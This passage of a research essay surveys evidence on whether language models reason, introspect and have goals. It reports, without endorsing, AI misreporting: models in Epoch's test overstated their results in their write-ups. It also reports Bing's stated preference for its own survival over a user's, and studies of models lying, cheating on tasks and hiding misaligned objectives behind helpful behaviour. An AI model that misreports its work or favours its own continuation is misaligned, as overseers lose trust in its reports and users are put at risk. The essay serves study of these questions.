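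This kind of criticism is useful because it predicts that a model will fail wherever the shortcut stops working. It has much less force against a new theorem, because Clever Hans needed a questioner who knew the answer, and nobody knew how to prove the Unique Games Conjecture.

In *The Refutability Gap*, published in January, Mossel (2026) argued that researchers were presenting claims of reasoning by language models in a way that made them impossible to refute. Outsiders can't search the training data to see whether a result is new. Companies keep changing the models, so nobody can repeat the experiments. Researchers often leave out the conversations that would show whether the person or the model had the important idea, and they rarely report failed attempts. Tao similarly described "a big sea of unreported failures" to Quanta Magazine.

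These are good reasons to distrust claims about how *often* models succeed. They matter less to whether a model can do something at all, because one genuine success shows that it can, regardless of how many times it failed before. Later results also met some of Mossel's demands. A proof that no human had found cannot have come from the training data, and Gasarch reported roughly how many problems OpenAI's model had attempted before its October release. It is still often hard to tell how much the people contributed. Mossel's standard should also apply to anyone who claims that language models cannot reason, and they should be able to name a result that would prove the claim wrong.

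### New languages and new methods

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins argues that language models can't invent new language, a capability that mathematics doesn't test. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, such as mathematics, chess or predicting how proteins fold, where people have already agreed on the rules or the data. In the 1980s researchers claimed that a program called BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but it started from data that already fitted them. Kepler had to decide which observations to trust and what to look for.

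Collins argues that scientists settle such questions as a community and develop new language in the process. A language belongs to the group that speaks it, and people acquire it by living in the group. Language models imitate members of these groups very well because they have learned from what the members wrote, but they don't take part in the groups' work.

The argument addresses something that the mathematical results leave open. Its weak point is the bridging premise that models stay outside the community. That describes how people have used them so far, and agents already exchange messages with scientists and run experiments on computers. A model can also coin a term easily, but getting specialists to adopt it is difficult and depends on them as much as on the model. When Collins asks whether anyone can build a machine that fully mimics human intelligence, he answers "Not yet", which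 is a much weaker claim than "can't".

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a more measurable test of open-ended work. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though the method was not new to them.

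These results are poor for a generation of models that was solving famous problems in mathematics. One likely reason is that a proof can be checked step by step, while the value of a training method shows up only in slow, noisy experiments. The test supports the claim that models are much weaker at open-ended research than at proving theorems, but it gives little support to the claim that they will stay that way, because the 15% score could rise.

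### Claims that no result could refute

Several of the surviving criticisms still make predictions. The table gives a result that would count against each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Models reach answers through shortcuts | Their accuracy holds up when testers remove the shortcuts |
| Models cannot help to create a science's new concepts | Specialists adopt a model's concept to settle what counts as data in their field |
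| Models cannot do open-ended research | A model matches a human training method that it has never seen |
| What models do is not real reasoning, whatever they produce | Nothing |

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The answers look fluent to people outside, but Searle held that nobody in the room understands them. Because he assumed perfect performance, no performance can refute his argument, and the argument doesn't predict that a machine will fail at anything.

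Shojaee and colleagues appealed to the Chinese room to explain why they had not let models use tools, writing that tools would raise the scores but would not improve the reasoning. Excluding tools is sensible if they only wanted to measure what a model can do unaided. But if they meant that no success with tools could ever count as reasoning, they were defining reasoning in a way that would also exclude the work of a mathematician who uses pencil and paper.

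Bender and Koller's claim is easier to test than Searle's. They predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and they proposed some. A defender of their view can respond to the models' later successes by retreating to Searle's position, that the answers are right but nothing understands them. That may be true, but it gives no basis for forecasting which proofs a model will fail to find or which jobs it will be unable to do.

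## Whether language models can introspect

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer may be false. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One process put the total at roughly 92, while a parallel process worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one the researchers had traced.

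### A true report with the right cause

In these experiments, a model counts as introspecting when it accurately reports one of its own internal states, the state causes the report, and the model arrives at the report by a route that an outside observer lacks. Philosophers call the last condition privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to go by what you do or say.

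Claude's account of the sum fails as introspection because it is false, but a true report can fail too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to. The model would write the same thing if its developers had secretly given it a different design.

Other reports fail only on privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models about their own temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. A model can guess that its temperature is high from the odd text it has just written, but so can any other model that reads the text. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection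 in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) defend a weaker definition, under which a report only has to reflect the model's internal activity at the time. The stricter definition, which requires privileged access, is more useful here because a success under it is harder to explain without introspection.

(The outside observer is someone who sees only the text. Researchers can also measure a model's activity directly, and they sometimes learn more from it than the model reports.)

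None of these conditions mentions consciousness. Lindsey leaves open whether models have any subjective experience, and the experiments below don't address it.

People give three main reasons for thinking that language models cannot introspect:

1. Models learned to describe themselves from text that people wrote, so their self-reports only copy human ones.
2. The network has no path from its inner states to its reports.
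3. Only conscious beings can introspect, and language models are not conscious.

### The path from earlier tokens to later ones

The claim that a model has no path to its earlier computation is the easiest to check, because it concerns the model's design. If everything a model computed for a token disappeared once the program picked the next one, a model asked about its earlier work would have only the text to work from.

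A transformer keeps much more than the words of a text. At each layer, the attention step turns a token's list of numbers into a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which contributes information to them according to that relevance. The program stores these keys and values, so when the model answers a question about an earlier sentence, it uses intermediate results from processing that sentence.

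Later tokens have limited access to earlier computation, though. In an 80-layer model, they can read the output of layer 30 at layer 31, which leaves 49 more layers to turn it into words. They can read the output of layer 79 only at the last layer, where almost no processing remains. The output of layer 80 affects them only through the choice of token. The model also never receives its own weights as input, so it can't count its layers by inspecting them.

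In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can use the stored results. While a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters processed the first turn of a short conversation, they added a pattern representing a concept, such as love or programming, to its middle layers. Then they removed the pattern, kept the stored keys and values, and asked the model whether anyone had inserted a concept. The conversation's text was identical with and without the insertion, so any difference in the model's answers had to come from the stored results.

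At first, the insertions made almost no difference to the probability of "yes", which was 0.2% without one and 0.3% with one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might detect an insertion. The probability rose to 39.9% with an insertion, but only to 0.8% without one. Answers to easy questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater, hardly shifted. Answers to trickier ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points, so part of the effect may be a general loss of confidence.

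The signal was also much stronger inside the network than in its answers. Around layer 60 of 64, the internal activity pointed almost entirely to "yes", but the last two or three layers weakened the signal. The document did not help every model, and it made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate.

A path can also exist before a model has learned to use it. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave the model OLMo 3 nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activity on one of them and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to identify the disturbed sentence from the model's activity. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

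| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights. The network's design alone therefore carries the information, and training teaches the model to report it. The 89.6% figure comes from favourable conditions, in which the disturbance was four times as large as the model's typical activity and was applied at the first layer. When Rubin and colleagues applied it six layers later, the trained model was right only 37.7% of the time.

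### Whether a model predicts itself best

The argument from imitation holds for ordinary conversation. Novels, diaries and advice columns are full of people describing their thoughts, so a model could write a convincing account of an inner life without examining anything. But the conclusion that models cannot introspect also depends on the premise that a model has no other source for what it writes about itself. Testing that premise requires facts about a model that its training text doesn't contain.

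In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked a model questions about how it would respond to a prompt. For example, they asked for the second character of its response to "Near the summits of Mount", without letting it write the response first. If the model would have responded with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u".

They fine-tuned Llama 70B on 30,000 questions of this sort about its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour. Then they did the same with the roles reversed. On types of prompt left out of the fine-tuning, each model consistently predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Neither should have had this advantage if the models had only their training examples to go on.

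| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, so general ability doesn't explain why Llama was better at predicting its own behavior. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

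In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a thousand of another model's answers, none of which were self-descriptions, to change its behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Models' advantage in predicting their own behavior covered a narrow range of questions. They could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of a response. They could predict whether they would give in when a user questioned their answer, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama slightly better (76.5% correct) than Llama did about itself (74.5%). Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts the second character of its response by working out the response internally and then reading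 off the character, which would be feasible for a one-word response but not for a whole story.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised a good objection to this design in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama may predict its own behavior better than GPT-4o does only because the two models differ in many ways. A fairer test would compare Llama's predictions with those of a nearly identical model.

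They looked for privileged access in 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For two versions of a sentence, one grammatical and one not, they measured the model's real preference from the probabilities it gave them:

preference = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

They also asked each model directly which sentence was better English. If models can introspect about such preferences, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than its near twin's. The answers did not, either on this task or when models had to choose which next word was more likely. Even within one model, the correlation between stated and measured preferences on the grammar task never exceeded 0.25. Most models still answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood them.

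Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, which may partly explain why their results differ from Binder's. But such training doesn't always give a model an advantage in predicting itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their responses, and each predicted the other as well as it predicted itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), however, reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour, though how well they use it varies from task to task.

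Language models have done poorly when asked to predict the behaviour that people most want to know about. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, gave in to pressure, lied, cheated on tasks or broke rules in various situations, and asked the models to predict how often they would. The table shows how well the predictions tracked the models' real behaviour, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

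| What they asked | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| How would you behave, given a description of the situation? | 0.04 |
| How would you behave on these exact test questions? | 0.24 |
| How would a capable AI agent behave on these exact questions? | 0.28 |
| How would you behave on these questions? (average answer from the *other* models) | 0.35 |

So asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. The one consistent difference was that models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about "you" than when asked about a generic agent. Blandfort and Pawar did not find that the leading models knew themselves any better than other models did. This is what we would expect from the argument from imitation, and it gives developers good reason not to rely on a model's description of its own character.

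### Inserting a concept

Predicting behaviour tests introspection indirectly. In work that he first published in October 2025, Lindsey instead put a known state into a model and asked about it. To find the pattern for "bread", he recorded the model's activity after a request to tell him about bread and subtracted the average for other words. The difference is a list of numbers, v. He then added it to the activity h of one layer while the model answered another question:

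new h = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might insert a thought and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

A response counted as a success only if the model said it had detected something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, it could have inferred the insertion from reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an insertion, it never reported one. This makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely, so chance can't explain the successes.

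Naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. Inserting the pattern for bread makes a model more likely to write "bread" on any topic, so a model that has to name some word will often pick the right one. The "yes" is stronger evidence, because bread has no particular connection with the idea that somebody has inserted a thought. An insertion might still make a model more likely to say "yes" in general, so Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no", and found that insertions did not produce more "yes" answers to them.

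Most trials failed. After one insertion of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger insertions often produced nonsense.

Lindsey also tested for introspection without asking the model to introspect. He inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, at a point where it made no sense, and then asked the model about it. The model normally replied that the word was an accident. But if he had also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity just before that point, it accepted the word as its own and gave a reason for it. The model apparently consulted a record of what it had been about to write, as well as the text of the conversation.

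### Apples and false alarms

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, from Qwen and Llama. At its best layer, the Qwen model detected 53.9% of the insertions, but it named no more than 13.9% correctly at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". The two models raised no false alarms in 80 trials. Apparently, they could detect an insertion without identifying the concept, and guessed a common, pleasant, concrete noun instead.

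Their extra controls gave less clear results than Lindsey's. At many layers, an insertion made the Qwen model just as likely to claim that another model had received an inserted thought as to claim that it had received one itself. Even at a setting without this problem, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as if it had hands. When asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes 16% of the time. It said yes more often to the real question than to any of these, so a bias towards "yes" explains some of the detections but not all.

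Later work with other models also found few false alarms. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a model that can process images detected and named 33% of 100 new concepts, with three false alarms in 972 trials.

We can avoid the problem of naming by using disturbances that have no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two sentences and disturbed the activations on one of them, either by adding random noise or by setting some activations to zero. At suitable strengths, every model could identify the disturbed sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%. The models also answered correctly when asked which sentence was about animals, so they weren't just choosing the disturbed sentence whatever the question.

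### Noticing that something is odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model can succeed in Lindsey's experiment without introspecting. In his trials, "someone changed my activity" and "something is unusual" were always true together. To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they changed only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Two models that had done well in the original experiment often reported inserted thoughts in these trials too. Given a choice between a manipulated prompt, an inserted thought and neither, the models could not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

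This refutes the idea that these models recognise tampering as tampering. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they can report an internal state. Someone can know they are dizzy without knowing whether wine or an ear infection caused it. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor of internal states might not identify the source of a disturbance. In the experiments that kept the text fixed, the model had no odd prompt to respond to, so its report must have depended on its internal activity.

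Singh and colleagues' deeper objection is about the process that produces the report. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number inside it passed a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and have the right cause, but they would not call this introspection. They require a second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state. Lindsey's definition also requires one, and he acknowledged that he had not shown it directly.

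In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced what happens inside one model, Gemma 3 27B. By default, components they call gates push the model to answer "no". Hundreds of thousands of other components each respond weakly to particular kinds of disturbance. When enough of them respond, they suppress the gates, and the model can answer "yes". Resetting the main gates to their normal values cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely separate components in later layers, which fits the wrong guesses of "apple".

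*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a similar split in a task where models had to report which token had changed. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and another helped it choose the position. These mechanisms are more elaborate than a single threshold, but they may still only detect changes, as an alarm does. Nobody has shown that they represent the model's own state as a state.

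Macar and colleagues also found that the argument from imitation fits models that have had only their initial training. At that stage, Gemma claimed to detect an inserted thought about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model whose training stages they could compare, false alarms nearly disappeared after training on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

Training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues disabled the part of Gemma's activity that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Training can therefore lead a model to say it has no inner states to report, just as it can lead a model to say it has them.

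### How people explain themselves

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often misdescribe the causes of their own behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of them, and the pair on the far left by only 12%. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and almost everybody denied that it could have mattered. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without knowing that it is made up.

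Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own actions using common beliefs about why anyone would act that way. In another of their examples, students assessed a job applicant and then rated how much various facts had influenced them. Their ratings were mostly wrong and closely matched the guesses of students who had not assessed the applicant. Blandfort and Pawar's models did something similar when their predictions about themselves were no better than their predictions about AI agents in general.

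Claude seems to have made the same mistake when it described how it added 36 and 59. It gave the explanation most people would give for a sum. If this showed that language models cannot introspect, the stockings experiment would show that people can't either, so the argument proves too much. Nisbett and Wilson concluded more narrowly that people had little access to the processes behind their judgements but could report other private facts, such as what they were attending to or feeling.

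The evidence for introspection is stronger in people than in language models. Doctors rely on patients' reports of pain every day, and those reports usually fit the other evidence. For language models, most successes so far involve states that researchers created artificially.

### The argument from consciousness

If someone defines introspection as the inspection of conscious experience, then an unconscious model cannot introspect, whatever its rates of hits and false alarms. The dispute then becomes whether models are conscious. Like Searle's Chinese room argument, the argument from this definition yields no prediction about what a model can report.

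The argument could also mean that only a conscious system can produce true reports about its own states that those states cause by a private route. This claim is testable, and the experiments with fixed text count against it unless the models are conscious. Some philosophers would also explain consciousness by thoughts about one's own states, rather than the other way round. Lederman and Mahowald mention David Rosenthal's theory that a state is conscious when the system has a suitable thought about it. On that theory, a critic would have to show that models lack such thoughts before concluding that they are not conscious.

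### "Cannot", "unreliably" or "only for some states"

Under the definition used here, the claim that language models cannot introspect is false. A few models detect changes that do not appear in the text, with very few false alarms. If introspection also requires a second-order representation, the question is open, because the experiments have neither found one nor ruled it out.

The language models that researchers have tested introspect unreliably, but that may change. Macar and colleagues trained a single list of numbers that, when added to Gemma's internal activity, raised its detection of new inserted concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. They also cite Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of insertions and name 71.2% of the concepts.

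The evidence best fits the view that language models can introspect on only some of their states. They can report some large disturbances to their internal states and some features of a short answer they are about to give. They have done badly at reporting their grammatical preferences, their methods of calculation and how they would behave under pressure. Their design explains part of this pattern, since the results of the last layers hardly reach later tokens, but it doesn't explain why a model can't describe how it adds. Training might extend the range of states that models can report.

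Researchers will have to check that models trained this way base their reports on their own activity, since a model can answer correctly without doing so. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to report their own activity did so accurately under normal conditions, but that their reports often failed to change accordingly when experimenters altered the activity. The models had learned to infer the right answer from something else. Including such alterations in the training removed most of the problem.

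## Whether language models can have goals

A chess program plays as if it wants to win. Anyone who assumes that it does can predict that it will take an undefended queen, even without seeing its code. The program may also contain a formula that scores positions, and a programmer who changes the formula changes which positions it plays for. But the program has no body to maintain, and losing does not harm it. Whether a chess program or a language model has a goal depends on what we mean by "goal".

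### Three meanings of "goal"

A *predictive goal* is a pattern in behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) quotes a recent version of this view from Goldstein and Lederman, in which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

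An *internal goal* is a state inside the system that steers it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines a desire as a state that represents a situation the system is to bring about, or that ranks several such situations.

A *bodily goal* comes from something a living thing needs to survive or reproduce. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about an animal's drives, while researchers still dispute which drives, if any, a language model has.

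| Meaning | What would count as evidence | Does a chess program have one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive goal | Assuming the goal predicts behaviour in new situations | Yes |
| Internal goal | Changing the internal state changes what the system works towards | Yes, if it scores positions |
| Bodily goal | The system is alive and has needs | No |

People often disagree about whether language models can have goals because they mean different things by "goal". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores its plans and observations as text, can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. Someone who replies that software has no needs is talking about bodily goals, which doesn't contradict this conclusion. Similarly, an engineer who says an agent "wants" to pass a test is predicting what it will do, and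 a philosopher who says it wants nothing may fully agree with that prediction.

Some disagreements remain even when everyone uses the terms in the same way. *AI Wellbeing* acknowledges that some philosophers may deny that language agents have desires, because they think a desire must work inside a system roughly as it does inside a person.

### Selection and pursuit

The most common argument against goals in language models is that developers train them to predict text, so predicting text is all they do. This confuses what a system was selected for with what it pursues. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, so the same reasoning would imply that leaving descendants is all people pursue. But people also pursue friendship, money and chess titles, and many use contraception.

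The comparison doesn't show that language models do have goals. Evolution also selected mosses for leaving descendants, and few people would say a moss has an internal goal. The gap might also be smaller in AI, because evolution could shape behaviour only through genes, which leave much for each brain to learn, while gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly.

Even so, the gap appears in trained networks. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a simulated mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. The network had been rewarded for finding cheese, but nothing in its training required it to distinguish the cheese from the corner.

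In 2023 Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside a similar network and found parts that tracked the position of the cheese. They could often draw the mouse to a chosen place by altering the activity of those parts. This is the kind of evidence needed to show that a network has an internal goal, though this network was much simpler than a language model.

The argument also has a false bridging premise, since developers now train models with reinforcement learning on tasks as well. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) are sceptical of many claims about AI's hidden aims, but they accept that agents already set themselves intermediate goals that nobody gave them. For example, an agent working on a coding problem may decide to download a software library and then do it.

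It's harder to tell what a model trained this way is ultimately aiming at. If the reward came from passing automatic tests, the model may have learned to write good code, to pass tests or to produce whatever a grader will accept. These aims lead to the same behaviour until they conflict, as the cheese and the corner did. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues more generally that many sets of beliefs and goals can fit the same behaviour, and that there may be no fact about which set a system really has.

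### The role-play account

Even a model that only predicts text can produce text about goals, because people with goals wrote its training data. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user that if it had to choose between the user's survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, explain such remarks as role-play. Characters in dialogue on the internet often fear death, and in many familiar stories AI systems turn on people to save themselves. A model that continues a conversation in the most plausible way will sometimes continue it as one of these characters.

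Shanahan and colleagues distinguish the characters a language model plays from the simulator, which is the model together with the software that picks tokens from its output. A character can appear to have goals, but they argue that the simulator has none of its own, "not even simulated versions". They reject the idea that a user who tricks a chatbot into making threats has exposed its real self, because the model can play pleasant and nasty characters equally well.

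Shanahan and colleagues think a conversation gradually narrows down the character a model plays, whereas an actor chooses one in advance. They compare the model to a chatbot playing twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but the chatbot only has to give consistent answers, so many objects remain possible at every stage. If the user gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different one.

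This is a good account of the base models it describes, but current products differ from them in two ways. First, reasoning models routinely write hidden text before they answer, and as long as the software keeps that text, the model can stick to an object or a plan. Shanahan and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, which says a chatbot could write the object down in a hidden monologue. Second, developers use reinforcement learning to train the model to play one character, the helpful assistant, in almost every conversation. Shanahan and colleagues wrote that the effect of such training on their account was "unclear", and that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

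*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) cites later studies that found stable patterns inside models corresponding to their characters. If training has built one character into a model's weights, it is less obvious what we add by saying that the model merely plays that character.

The role-play account predicts that a model's apparent aims should change when its role changes, so an aim that persisted across very different roles would be evidence against it. But the account gives little reason to expect a model to be harmless. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if an agent tricks someone into sending real money, that person would get little comfort from learning that the agent was only playing a part.

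### Having nothing at stake

Failing at a task leaves a language model unchanged, whereas an animal dies if it can't find food. Some people conclude from this that a model's goals are never really its own. Shanahan and colleagues similarly write that a chatbot acts but "doesn't act *for itself*".

Language models have no bodily goals, and no experiment is needed to establish this. But it is a mistake to use this fact to predict what models will do, because the prediction also assumes that only a being with something at stake can pursue an end effectively. A heat-seeking missile is a counterexample. It has no needs, yet it corrects its course towards a moving target and destroys itself if it succeeds. People also sometimes pursue ends that do their bodies no good, as hunger strikers do.

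A language model's lack of a stake in achieving its aims may matter a great deal to whether a person can wrong it by frustrating them, but it is almost no evidence about how hard the model will work towards them.

### Measuring pursuit

Dennett's idea allows for degrees, since a goal can predict behaviour well or badly. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned it into a number. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left end or the right end. It moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. Their method has three steps:

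1. Suppose that the mouse wants cheese. Work out how it would behave at every level of skill, from hopeless to perfect, making its behaviour otherwise as random as possible.
2. Find the level of skill that best predicts what the mouse really does.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction made by coin flip.

They measure accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to the mouse's actual choice. The best prediction here is that the mouse goes the right way 80% of the time, so

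goal-directedness = (0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69. The score would be 0 if the mouse moved at random, or if its movements made no difference to whether it got cheese. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, because a long series of good choices is less likely to be an accident. Ten choices like this one would allow a score of up to 6.9.

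A mouse that always ran *away* from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. A clockwork mouse that turned towards the smell of cheese would get the same score. The score therefore measures predictive goals, but doesn't show whether the mouse has an internal goal or an appetite.

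Language models raise a further difficulty, because one that fails at a task may lack ability rather than effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

For example, suppose a model that chose blocks at random would build a tower 15 centimetres high on average, the model could reach 18 if it used all its abilities, and it builds one of 17.25. Its goal-directedness is (17.25 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.75. A model that is bad at building towers can still score 1 if it builds the tallest one it can.

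In one task, Everitt and colleagues gave a model three, four or five simulated blocks and asked it to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, and the average of sixteen by only 0.2. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block, then used the results to calculate how well it should do at building the tower. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with Wikipedia articles interrupting the task and a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's choice.

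The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each version of each task. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and both scored very high on the task with interruptions. The most common fault was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

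Telling one of the models to "really go for it" slightly improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

These scores count against the claim that language models cannot pursue a goal that someone sets them. They don't show whether a model has aims apart from the prompt, which Everitt and colleagues did not test. A low score could even result from such an aim, since developers often train models to keep answers short and finish quickly, and a model that has learned this will measure too little. The models tested are also old, and agents that now finish software jobs lasting a day or more have to keep to a task for much longer than these did.

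Behaviour may become less informative about goals as models improve. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong internal objective could still behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective. Two systems with different internal goals would then have the same predictive goal for as long as being helpful served both internal goals.

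### Preferences that depend on the question

If a model has goals, it should prefer some outcomes to others, and its preferences should fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 23 models with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly made each model choose between two outcomes, in both orders. Then they gave every outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

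P(model chooses x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ turns a difference in value into a probability, which is 50% when the values are equal and 84% when they differ by the square root in the formula.

One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. The fitted values also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted value more than 60% of the time.

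Mazeika and colleagues also looked for internal goals, and found that they could predict an outcome's fitted value from a model's internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the activity contains information about the preferences. To show that the activity steers the model's choices, someone would have to alter it and see the choices change, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze.

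Their most publicised finding was that GPT-4o's answers implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

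This makes it much less plausible that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities that would govern its actions. It doesn't rule out such a ranking, because developers train chatbots to give tactful answers, and "No preference" could be one. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked outright.

Khan and colleagues asked five models survey questions about social values and changed only the order of the options, or whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries.

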